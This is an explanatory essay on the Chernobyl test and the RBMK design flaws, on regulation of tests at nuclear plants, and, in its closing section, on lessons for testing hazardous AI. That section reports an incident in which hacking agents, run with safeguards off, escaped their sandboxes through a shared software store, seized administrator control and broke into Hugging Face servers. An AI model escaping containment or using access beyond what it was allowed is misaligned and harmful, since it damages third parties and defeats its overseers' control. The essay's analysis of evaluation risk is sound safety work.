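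Anatoly Dyatlov, the station's deputy chief engineer, wrote the test programme and was in the control room that night. In 1991 he conceded in Nuclear Engineering International that its section on safety measures looked blank, but said staff had taken the measures beforehand. These mostly involved moving other equipment to a reserve power supply, which protected the plant against an electrical failure but did not address the chain reaction.

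### A reactor that gained reactivity as it boiled

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water boiled in about 1,660 vertical tubes that held the fuel. Because graphite slowed the neutrons, the water mainly absorbed them, so turning it into steam strengthened the chain reaction.

The size of this effect depended on the fuel. A fresh core also contained about 240 extra absorbers, which made the void coefficient negative. Operators removed them as the fuel aged, and the coefficient became positive. INSAG-7 puts it at 0.0002 to 0.00025 for each percent of the coolant's volume that turned to steam. Filling the whole core with steam would therefore add

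100 × (0.0002 to 0.00025) = 0.020 to 0.025

or 4 to 5 β, since β is only about 0.005 in partly used fuel. One β is enough to make a reactor prompt critical. The designers had calculated that a loss of coolant would add 2 β at first and then shut the reactor down.

Near full power, the Doppler effect in the fuel outweighed the effect of the steam, so a rise in power still reduced reactivity. At low power, the same rise produced a much larger volume of steam, and the overall feedback became positive. Shteynberg's commission found no calculations or measurements of this feedback below half power. No rule limited how long operators could run the reactor at those levels.

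The emergency shutdown was slow and had a serious flaw. The control rods took 18 seconds to travel the full height of the core, which was seven metres. Below most of them hung 4.5 metres of graphite, the "graphite tips" of popular accounts. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn, so that moving the rod had more effect. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so a falling rod raised the reactivity at the bottom of the core as the graphite pushed this water out. At 0.4 metres a second, that took

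1.25/0.4 ≈ 3.1 seconds

Meanwhile the absorbing part of the rod was only starting to enter the top. Whether a scram added reactivity overall depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. Operators expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, the control rods remaining in the core, counted as equivalent standard rods. Calculations made after the accident show how much it mattered:

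| Operating reactivity margin | Effect of a scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Removes a great deal of reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Removes less than 1 β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Adds reactivity for the first eight seconds |

A computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to take its readings and work out the margin. The operators knew the minimum margin was 15 rods, but thought its purpose was to let them keep the power evenly spread through a core almost 12 metres wide. The rules did not mention that the scram depended on the margin, and no alarm sounded when it was too low.

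### The night of the test

The plan was to lower the reactor's power from 3,200 megawatts of heat to 700, run the test, and shut down for maintenance.

| Time | Event | Power (MW) | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Staff begin to lower the power | 3,200 | 31 |
| 07:10 | The computed margin falls below the minimum | 1,500 | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Staff disconnect the emergency cooling; the grid controller asks for a delay | About 1,600 | |
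| 23:10 | Staff resume lowering the power | About 1,600 | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power collapses | From 500 to 30 | |
| 01:03 | Power settles | 200 | |
| 01:22:30 | The computer stores the data later used to find the margin | 200 | 6–8 |
| 01:23:04 | Valves cut off steam to the turbine | 200 | |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the scram button | About 200 | |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show high and rapidly rising power | Above 530 | |
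| 01:23:49 | Sensors detect a burst fuel channel | | |

The margin changed mainly because of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. It forms in the fuel as radioactive iodine decays. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After operators reduce power, fewer neutrons destroy the xenon while the iodine already in the fuel keeps producing more, so xenon builds up for several hours. Operators compensate by pulling out control rods.

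The records only partly support the common claim in popular accounts that the nine-hour delay filled the core with xenon. The reactivity margin fell during the morning, after the first cut in power, but had recovered to 26 rods by the end of the delay. (The morning reading of 13.2 rods was too low because the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods.) The more damaging xenon build-up came after midnight.

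At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, power fell almost to zero. Investigators never established why. After four or five minutes, the staff began to raise it again by withdrawing control rods while xenon was accumulating. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 megawatts, 6% of full power, and Dyatlov decided to run the test at that level.

They then started the last two of the reactor's eight main pumps, as the programme required. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, so nearly all the water was liquid that could still boil, and it was only a few degrees below its boiling point.

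When the valves closed, four pumps began to slow down with the turbine. Over the next 35 seconds, water flow fell by 10 to 15%. Dyatlov cites a calculation that the reduced flow added 0.00024 of reactivity, or about 5 cents, which the automatic control rods could easily offset. The instruments recorded no rise in power. Then the operator pressed the scram button, and nearly all the rods started down together.

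Xenon was densest in the middle of the core, so the top and bottom behaved almost like separate reactors. As the rods entered, power fell at the top and surged at the bottom. In the commission's reconstruction, fuel at the bottom overheated, broke up and burst its tubes. The space around the core could safely vent the steam from two broken tubes. Steam from three or four was enough to begin lifting the roughly 2,000-tonne plate on top of the core, and the plate's movement jammed the rods halfway down. Water throughout the core then flashed to steam, producing the full void effect.

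### From operator error to faulty design

Soviet delegates explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. Their report, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), gave the main cause as an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and made it the basis of their first review, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear specialists trying to reassure an anxious public at home also endorsed the emphasis on human error.

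The delegates left out the flaw in the control rods, although some Soviet specialists had blamed it almost at once. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow wrote to the institute's director that the reactor's design had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. Volkov then wrote to the country's leaders. In June the director, A. P. Aleksandrov, chaired two meetings where the accident was blamed entirely on staff errors. He had a conflict of interest, because his institute had been scientific manager of the RBMK project.

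Western analysts found the flaw in a different way. They calculated that steam alone would hardly have produced the power surge the delegates had described, so they looked for another source of reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect in 1987.

By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had dropped or changed most of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
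| They broke a ban on running below 700 megawatts | No such ban existed |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic scram that would have saved the reactor | The rules required this at low power, and the scram might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They ran all eight pumps | No rule forbade it, though the flow in some pumps was too high |
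| They let the operating reactivity margin fall too low | They did, and it was more dangerous than the first review had realised |

The group now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, but it still condemned the staff for changing the test on the spot. When the reactor failed to reach the planned power, they should have stopped while someone evaluated the new conditions. Instead, they tested the reactor in a state that no procedure described and no independent body had examined.

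### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov rejected both reviews. He had received a radiation dose of about 600 rem in the accident and was in prison from December 1986 to October 1990. In his 1995 reply to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International, he was defending his own conduct, but several of his technical points are sound.

The advisers thought water might have been boiling near the bottom of the core before the surge, and the pumps might have failed. Dyatlov replied that the higher flow also raised the pressure at the inlet, so boiling began only near the top. Shteynberg's commission also placed the steam in the upper part of the core. The pumps' recorded flow did not collapse until 01:23:47, four seconds after the power alarms, which suggests that the surge caused the collapse.

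He also argued that the slowing turbine had nothing to do with the explosion. If the staff had abandoned the test at the last moment and shut the reactor down, they would have pressed the same button with the same result. The records support this argument. The test mattered because it was the reason the staff kept the reactor running at low power.

Dyatlov's defence of the low margin is weaker. He calculated that the seven or so missing rods had increased the void effect by 0.0014, only about 5% of the total of 0.025 to 0.030. But the shortage also meant that the scram increased reactivity, whereas with 15 rods in the core it would have reduced it slightly. Dyatlov answered that operators could not have known this and that a properly designed rod would never behave that way. Both statements are true and explain why the staff broke the limit, but they don't show that breaking it did little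 harm.

Dyatlov and INSAG-7 also disagree about why the test was run at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. The advisers believed that the staff could not reach 700. Dyatlov insisted that he chose 200 because it was enough for the test. He said he had written 700 into the programme only because he expected to check the main safety valves just beforehand, which takes a great deal of steam. If so, the planned power had no safety purpose, which helps to explain why changing it seemed harmless. It also means that he changed it by choice, with no one outside the control room to question the decision.

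Shteynberg's commission described how an RBMK could have had the same accident without a test or an improbable combination of violations, which undermines the 1986 verdict more than the preceding points do. If a grid fault had forced the reactor down from full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods, the rules would have required operators to hold it at 200 to 300 megawatts. Within about an hour, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods, and a scram could then have caused the accident.

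### What is still uncertain

No one has established for certain why the operator pressed the button. The Soviet delegates suggested in 1986 that rising power had prompted it, but the recordings show no rise. They fit better with the account of Dyatlov, who remembered a calm control room and a routine shutdown at the end of the work, and cited two other witnesses.

It is also unclear whether the rods alone could have destroyed the reactor. Three Soviet institutes simulated the scram in three dimensions and got very different results. In one model power peaked at 3.5 times its starting level, in another at about 9 times, and in the third at about 80 times. From 200 megawatts, those figures give peaks of

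700, 1,800 and 16,000 megawatts

Total power peaked at less than a quarter of full power in the first model and five times full power in the last. In all three models, power was about six times higher at the hottest point than on average, so severe local damage was possible even at a modest total power. None of the models reproduced alarms within three seconds of the emergency shutdown button being pressed. Dyatlov pointed out that the computer recorded only whole seconds, so the real interval could have been almost four seconds.

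Small errors in the starting conditions have large effects. In one calculation, the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of breaking up changed from 5 to 40 when the initial power distribution was varied by up to 20%. The institute that designed the reactor argued that the rods alone could not have caused enough damage and that something else, such as a leak or a failing pump, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission disagreed, because calculations this sensitive could not rule the rods out. An earlier study at the Kurchatov Institute had compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, and only the rod effect was consistent with them.

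INSAG-7 does not identify which flaw acted last, and argues that it does not matter because any of several could have destroyed the reactor. This is a good reason to repair all of them, which engineers did. It is less satisfactory as history, because the case against the operators depends partly on whether the reactor would have survived a normal shutdown at 700 megawatts. The commission thought it might have, but knew of no study that had tested this.

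### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The dangerous features of the RBMK were evident well before 1986. On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The reactor's reactivity margin had been well below 15 rods before the accident. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. But the ministry responsible for the design set up a commission whose members, according to the IAEA's Soviet annexes, understood that the reactor's characteristics were to blame. In 1976 they called for work on a faster emergency shutdown that could counter the effect of steam. According to Dyatlov, investigators also wanted a smaller void coefficient and different control rods.

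The plants received a new rule instead, which set the minimum margin of 15 rods. Nobody told their operators what had happened at Leningrad.

In late 1983, physicists starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the effect of the control rods and found that inserting them could add reactivity. Measurements during the start-up of Chernobyl's fourth reactor showed the same thing. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram at reduced power might increase reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed changing the rods and, until that was done, limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely.

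In February 1984, the chief designer wrote to the RBMK plants proposing that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The operating rules never included this limit. It would not have been enough anyway, since the commission calculated that a reactor could have met it with a margin of only three to five rods. INSAG-7 reports an apparently widespread view that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

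Operators had seen signs of the problem too. Dyatlov recalled that alarms for high or rapidly rising power had sometimes sounded just after a scram. Staff dismissed them as false because a scram is supposed to reduce power. In a 1987 report, Volkov criticised the power ministry for paying too little attention to repeated alarms of this kind.

The main technical remedies were announced less than six weeks after the explosion. Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core, which cut the reactivity gained from losing all the water from about 5 β to about 1 β. They lengthened the absorbing part of the rods and removed the column of water beneath them. They also doubled the minimum reactivity margin to 30 rods and added 24 fast rods that could remove more than 2 β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Most of these measures developed ideas proposed before the accident, so lack of knowledge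 had not prevented them earlier.

### Safety culture

In INSAG-1, the IAEA's advisers coined the term "safety culture" for what had been missing at Chernobyl. It means a dedication to safety throughout an organisation, which comes mainly from the attitudes of its managers. INSAG-7 applied the term to designers, builders, ministries and regulators as well as operators.

The term "safety culture" is easy to misuse, because an investigator can find a poor one behind almost any accident after the fact. It explains an accident only when it refers to specific practices, and there were several at Chernobyl. The staff left the emergency cooling disconnected for about 11 hours, although the test needed it off only briefly. This did not affect the accident, but it shows how lightly they regarded a vital system. Bonuses and penalties gave plants an incentive to produce electricity. Until 1984, the nuclear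 safety regulator was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors.

The designers habitually relied on written instructions instead of automatic protection. A specialist speaking for the Kurchatov Institute traced this habit to many years of running military reactors without accidents. He concluded in 1990 that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions". Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better and no worse than staff at other Soviet plants, which suggests that another crew could easily have done the same.

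### The same month at EBR-II

Twenty-three days before the explosion, Argonne's engineers in Idaho had also cut the power to a reactor's pumps and watched them slow down.

| | EBR-II, 3 April 1986 | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the reactor shut itself down as its pumps slowed? | Could a slowing turbine power the pumps? |
| What kept the pumps turning | Motor-generator sets, for about 95 seconds | A turbine generator, for about 36 seconds |
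| Starting power | Full power, as planned | 6% of full power, instead of the planned 22% |
| Earlier tests | Twelve years of them, including 18 milder losses of flow without scram | Three, which staff judged by the generator's output |
| Feedback at the test power | Measured again just before the test | Unknown |
| Automatic trips bypassed | Two, with a special scram in their place | One, as the rules required at low power |
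| Emergency shutdown | Ready to stop the reactor | Added reactivity at first |
| When conditions left the plan | Written limits and responses | Staff chose new conditions |

Chernobyl's staff were testing a generator and took the reactor's behaviour for granted, whereas Argonne's engineers were testing the EBR-II reactor itself, so they had to predict its behaviour and ask what else might fail. Judged by their plans alone, the EBR-II test looks much more dangerous, because Chernobyl's operators were running at low power and expected to shut down in the usual way.

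The comparison is unfair to the Chernobyl staff in one respect. Argonne ran its own experimental reactor, while the Chernobyl staff ran a commercial plant using instructions from designers who knew of a flaw and had not explained it.

Better discipline during the night might not have prevented the accident. EBR-II's team could safely abandon a test because the reactor's scram, or emergency shutdown, worked, but Shteynberg's commission believed, subject to further study, that a scram at Chernobyl would have damaged the core from about 00:30. Abandoning the test required a scram, so a rule for stopping it would have had to take effect when the power collapsed, before the staff withdrew control rods to raise it again.

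Argonne's practice of making small, harmless measurements first would have offered more protection. Physicists had made one of the important measurements at Chernobyl's fourth reactor when they checked the control rods during start-up in 1983. They found the flaw, but the operating instructions never included the finding.

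## How tests at operating plants are reviewed

At Chernobyl, staff ran an overdue commissioning (start-up) test on a working power station without approval from anyone outside the plant. Regulators review start-up tests before a plant opens, so they need a separate rule for tests proposed later.

### Starting a new plant in steps

Owners of American plants describe their start-up tests in the final safety analysis report, which sets out a plant's design and accident analyses. The tests begin before the reactor contains any fuel. In cold tests, engineers fill the cooling system with water and pressurize it beyond its design pressure to look for leaks. In hot functional tests, friction from the main pumps heats the water to operating temperature so staff can test valves, instruments and emergency equipment.

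The staff then load the fuel and approach criticality slowly, with a small neutron source in the core. The rate C at which detectors count neutrons is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor, so

C₀/C = (1 − k)/(1 − k₀)

where C₀ and k₀ are the starting values. Each doubling of the count rate halves the remaining distance to critical. If k is 0.96 at 100 counts a second, it is 0.99 at 400. After each step, the staff plot C₀/C and extend the line to zero to estimate where the reactor will become critical. If the estimate disagrees with the prediction, they stop.

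Staff next test the reactor at very low power, and then usually at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of full power. Each level ends at a hold point, where staff must wait until managers have compared the results with predictions and approved the next step. In some tests, staff deliberately trip the turbine or cut off outside power. At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, hot functional tests ended in July 2021, and the reactor first became critical in March 2023 and entered commercial service nearly five months later.

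### The rule for tests outside the safety report

A US regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, covers later tests. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives its text as of July 2026. A test counts as "not described" in the plant's safety report if it uses equipment outside the limits of the plant's design bases or in a way that conflicts with the report. The owner may run such a test without asking the NRC only if it requires no change to the technical specifications (the binding operating limits in the licence) and meets none of eight criteria.

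Four of the criteria cover "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two cover new types of accident and malfunctions with new results. Another applies if the test would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding, and the last applies if the owner departs from the safety report's methods of analysis. If a test meets any of the criteria, the owner must obtain a licence amendment before running it.

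If a test does not need the NRC's approval in advance, the plant's owner writes an evaluation, keeps it for five years and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The NRC may therefore first learn of a test long after it has taken place.

The NRC adopted these criteria in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). The older rule required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which, read literally, covered any increase. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, acknowledged that the industry's practice differed from what the NRC's staff expected. The disagreement had become urgent after the Millstone plant in Connecticut was found to be routinely moving its whole core into the storage pool during refuelling, a practice its safety report treated as abnormal.

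Industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed in NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), puts numbers on "minimal". For the radiation dose from an accident, an increase is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. With a calculated dose of 5 rem and a limit of 25, the owner may add 2 rem. But the new figure then becomes the baseline. Ten such changes would shrink the gap to

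20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7 rem

and raise the calculated dose to about 18 rem without any single change needing approval. For some accidents, lower dose guidelines would stop this sooner.

### A turbine rundown test under the American rule

Suppose the owner of an American pressurised-water reactor wants to know whether a slowing turbine could power the emergency pumps until the diesels start. The owner plans to hold the reactor at 20% power, disconnect the emergency cooling, block the scram that normally follows a turbine trip, and shut off the steam.

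This plan fails before the eight criteria apply, because the technical specifications require emergency cooling while the reactor is at power. If the owner instead keeps the emergency cooling available and uses the turbine to power only some of the pumps, the test still departs from the safety report, which says that emergency pumps run on outside power or diesels.

| Would the test... | Likely answer |
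|---|---|
| make an analysed accident more frequent? | Yes, if the main coolant pumps share the supply, because they would slow down too |
| make a malfunction more likely? | Yes, because falling voltage and frequency can trip or overheat pump motors |
| make an accident or malfunction worse? | Possibly, because blocking the scram delays the shutdown |
| allow a new type of accident? | Unknown until someone analyses the reactor in this state |
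| allow a malfunction with a new result? | Yes, if one generator fault could disable pumps meant to fail independently |
| exceed or alter a barrier limit? | Needs a calculation of fuel temperatures |
| depart from an approved method? | Only if the analysts use a different one |

(The third row combines two of the criteria.)

A single "yes" requires an amendment. The owner could avoid most of these problems by changing the test. The energy for the test comes from the spinning turbine, so the staff could scram the reactor first and connect the generator to a dummy load instead of the emergency pumps.

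Chernobyl's designers had not calculated the reactor's feedback below half power, so nobody at the plant had grounds to rule out a new type of accident. But staff who believed they were testing a generator might have checked only the wiring. The American rule also compares a test with the safety report, so it gives little protection against flaws missing from the report, as the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods would have been.

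### Who is in charge on the day

Approving a test plan does little good if staff change it halfway through. In 1991 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded after Three Mile Island, issued guidance on infrequent plant tests. It called for a named senior manager to oversee the test, a briefing for everyone involved, and agreed criteria for stopping, set beforehand. The manager is there partly to resist pressure to finish. It is hard to measure how well this works because tests stopped in time rarely become public.

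The IAEA's safety standards also call for a safety review of non-routine tests. The agency's guidance on plant modifications sorts proposals by their importance to safety and recommends that the regulator approve the most important ones in advance. These standards are advisory unless a country adopts them.

In Britain, every nuclear site licence has a standard condition covering any "modification or experiment" that may affect safety. Owners classify a proposal by how serious the result could be if it were badly conceived or carried out. The regulator can divide the work into stages and require its consent before each one. An American evaluation can clear a test because the calculated increase in risk is small, whereas British owners classify a test on the assumption that the calculation may be wrong. The British approach is closer to the reasoning that protected the SPERT-I crew, and is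 probably a better guide to which tests need outside review.

### Work that escaped proper review

Owners first judge whether they need approval, and the regulator may disagree. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 after concluding that the new design did not need prior approval under 50.59. In January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear in both units.

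The company proposed running Unit 2 at 70% power for five months and then inspecting the tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that this would be a test or experiment requiring a licence amendment. The company closed the plant the following month, so the NRC's commissioners later set the ruling aside as moot. The case left open whether a cautious restart of damaged equipment counts as a test.

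A clearer failure happened at Paks in Hungary in April 2003. A contractor was cleaning 30 used fuel assemblies in a new type of tank, in a water-filled pit beside the reactor. The cleaning finished, but the crane was busy, so the fuel stayed in the tank with a small pump circulating 21 tonnes of water an hour. The fuel gave off about 241 kilowatts of decay heat. If all the water had passed through the assemblies, it would have warmed by only

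241/(5.8 kg/s × 4.2 kJ/kg·°C) ≈ 10 °C

But much of the water bypassed the fuel assemblies. Steam collected in the tank, the fuel overheated for hours, and its brittle cladding broke apart when workers opened the lid and cold water rushed in. Nobody was seriously hurt. An IAEA team found that Hungary's regulator had underestimated the importance of the cleaning system and reviewed it less rigorously than it should have. As at Chernobyl, people had misjudged the type of work involved, in this case by treating a cooling problem as a cleaning job.

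### The complaint about delay

Plant owners have long complained that detailed rules distract from real hazards. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), Congress took up this complaint in the mid-1990s, and the NRC responded in 2000 with an oversight system based more on risk and performance. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, in Power Magazine, reports a similar objection to 50.59, that an owner with a more accurate method of analysis may need an amendment simply because the safety report describes an older one.

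An owner who expects a long review may decide not to run a useful test. This is a reasonable worry, but its size is unknown because nobody counts the tests that owners never propose. Defenders of the rule can reply that it lets owners approve ordinary tests themselves. Review mainly delays tests that go beyond the existing analysis, where an outside reviewer is most useful.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving owners more freedom by letting them use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions no more than minimally. The main limit, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), is that the change must add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ (one in two million) a year to the core damage frequency. The plant's total must stay below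 one in 10,000 a year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this option as being for changes to a plant, so it may not cover tests. If it did, averaging over a year would make short tests look very safe. A ten-hour test lasts about 0.00114 years, so it would stay within the limit even if it raised the core damage frequency during those hours by

5 × 10⁻⁷/0.00114 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year

At a plant with a normal frequency of one in 50,000, that would make each hour of the test about 23 times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. The criterion on new types of accident would still apply.

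The advisory committee broadly supported the overhaul but found little guidance on how owners should judge whether safety margins remained adequate. NRC staff now check these judgements when they review an amendment. The committee wanted staff to focus on them when auditing owners' early "self-approvals", and warned that so many changes made so quickly might contradict one another. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commissioners might consider a final version of the overhaul around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

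In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the committee's work. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman welcomed the change. The narrower role should save time on familiar designs, provided someone recognises which proposals are new.

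### Test reactors outside ordinary licensing

Private companies can now also test new reactors without an NRC licence. An executive order of May 2025 told the Department of Energy (DOE) to aim for at least three test reactors reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. DOE has long authorised reactors at its own laboratories, and its Reactor Pilot Program extends this to company projects on other sites. American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) and Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* show that at least five had succeeded by late 2026:

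| Reactor | Company | Place | First criticality | DOE programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Reactor Pilot Program |
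| Groves | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | August | Reactor Pilot Program |

DOE reviewed these projects itself. It approved a preliminary safety analysis for Mark-0 before Antares assembled the reactor (Patel, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, 2026). DOE said that Mark-0's first test confirmed the reactor "can operate safely", but this overstates the result. John Wagner, the Idaho laboratory's director, said the chain reaction had produced "essentially no measurable energy output". A test with so little heat provides almost no information about temperature feedback or the removal of decay heat. Antares's chief executive, Jordan Bramble, described criticality as the halfway point in DOE's process (American Nuclear Society, *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL*, 2026).

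Supporters emphasise speed. Oklo built Groves on an empty site and made it critical in less than a year. DOE lists the start-ups among the signs that the industry is recovering from decades of "regulatory paralysis", and credits President Trump (Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026)). The small size of some reactors also limits the danger. Ward 250 is designed to produce 100 kilowatts of heat, so even after a year at full power, its decay heat would fall to about one kilowatt within an hour of shutdown.

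Critics object that DOE, much like the AEC before it, both promotes nuclear power and judges its safety, and that it is now doing so against a political deadline. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned in 2025 that bypassing the independent regulator would lead to a serious accident. NPR reported in January 2026 that DOE had rewritten its internal safety orders and shared them with the companies before the public saw them. The successful reactor start-ups do little to answer these objections, because a reactor at almost zero power would probably do no harm even with a badly designed cooling system.

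DOE cannot license commercial reactors, so the companies still need the NRC's approval to sell power. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets them use analyses and test data from DOE and military projects. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). "We're going to build on that work, not repeat it," said Jeremy Bowen, who runs the NRC's advanced reactor office (NRC). How much test data the NRC can draw on depends on what the companies measure once their reactors are producing heat. Antares plans to reuse Mark-0's fuel in its next reactor, Mark-1, which is meant to generate electricity.

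## What the nuclear record offers for testing hazardous AI

Like reactor engineers, developers of advanced artificial intelligence face the problem that testing for a danger can create it. Before they release a model, they want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or break into computer networks on its own. The most direct way to find out is to let the model try something close to the real task. But if it succeeds, a model with that dangerous ability is already running on the developer's computers. Developers also have to remove some safeguards for the test, because they can't learn how well a model could attack a network if it refuses to try.

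In July 2026, a test of this kind did real damage. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing software for its hacking ability when the software got out of its test environment and broke into another company's servers.

### AI counterparts of the nuclear methods

Most of the nuclear methods have a rough equivalent in AI. Several of these equivalents use agents, AI models that can operate tools and work through long tasks without supervision.

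| Nuclear method | Nearest AI equivalent | Main weakness of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-effects test | Benchmark of one ability, such as exploiting a known software flaw | A high score does not show how much harm would follow |
| Integral test | An agent attempting a whole attack on a simulated network | The simulation may leave out what matters in a real one |
| Scaled rig | A smaller model trained in a similar way | No known equations connect its abilities to the larger model's |
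| Stepwise increase in power | Tests between stages of training | Developers seldom have a forecast to compare with the result |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | An attack broken into steps, each with a probability | Experts have to guess many of the numbers |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists. The paper describes benchmarks as useful for showing that an ability exists, but not how likely or harmful its use would be. The FLECHT cooling tests had a similar limit, because they could not show how much water a real core would get. Jackson and colleagues welcome more realistic tests, such as the "cyber ranges" run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

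Smaller models are the closest AI equivalent of a scaled test rig. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company put its largest planned training run on hold after the July incident while it trained and tested smaller models. This resembles the gradual approach at EBR-II, but Argonne's engineers also predicted the result of each step beforehand. OpenAI's summary mentions no such predictions.

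Of the nuclear industry's safety methods, risk assessment has been applied most directly to AI. Jackson and colleagues name the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration. One method they describe estimates risk by multiplying the frequency of attempted attacks by the chance that attackers complete every step and by the damage if they do. Analysts start from records of past attacks, then ask experts how a model with a given benchmark score would change each number.

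Most such calculations treat the numbers as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts give a model an even chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

But the experts may really be unsure about the model as a whole. If it is equally likely to be a strong model that succeeds at 90% of steps or a weak one that succeeds at 10%, each step still has an average chance of 50%. The chance of completing the attack is then

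(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2 ≈ 0.30

or about nine times higher. Common-cause failures have the same effect on a reactor's backup pumps.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is more cautious. Its framework sorts risks into bands instead of giving each a single probability, and it requires assessors to record their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues warn that classical risk assessment suits AI poorly because nobody can specify a general-purpose system's failures in advance, whereas nuclear engineers can specify a reactor's. They overstate the difference, because the Lewis panel concluded in 1978 that no one can list every path to a reactor accident, although the list for a reactor is surely more complete than one for a general-purpose AI system.

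### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the test that went wrong, is a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on a research model that it never planned to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. In July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do.

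Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The sandboxes had one service in common, an internal store from which agents could install software. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the store, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time an internal team notices |
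| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decide not to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store, and staff find that agents have gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins exposed online and shares them |
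| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents, which have also taken over one of its own research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes repairs that included replacing the stolen credentials and ensuring that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

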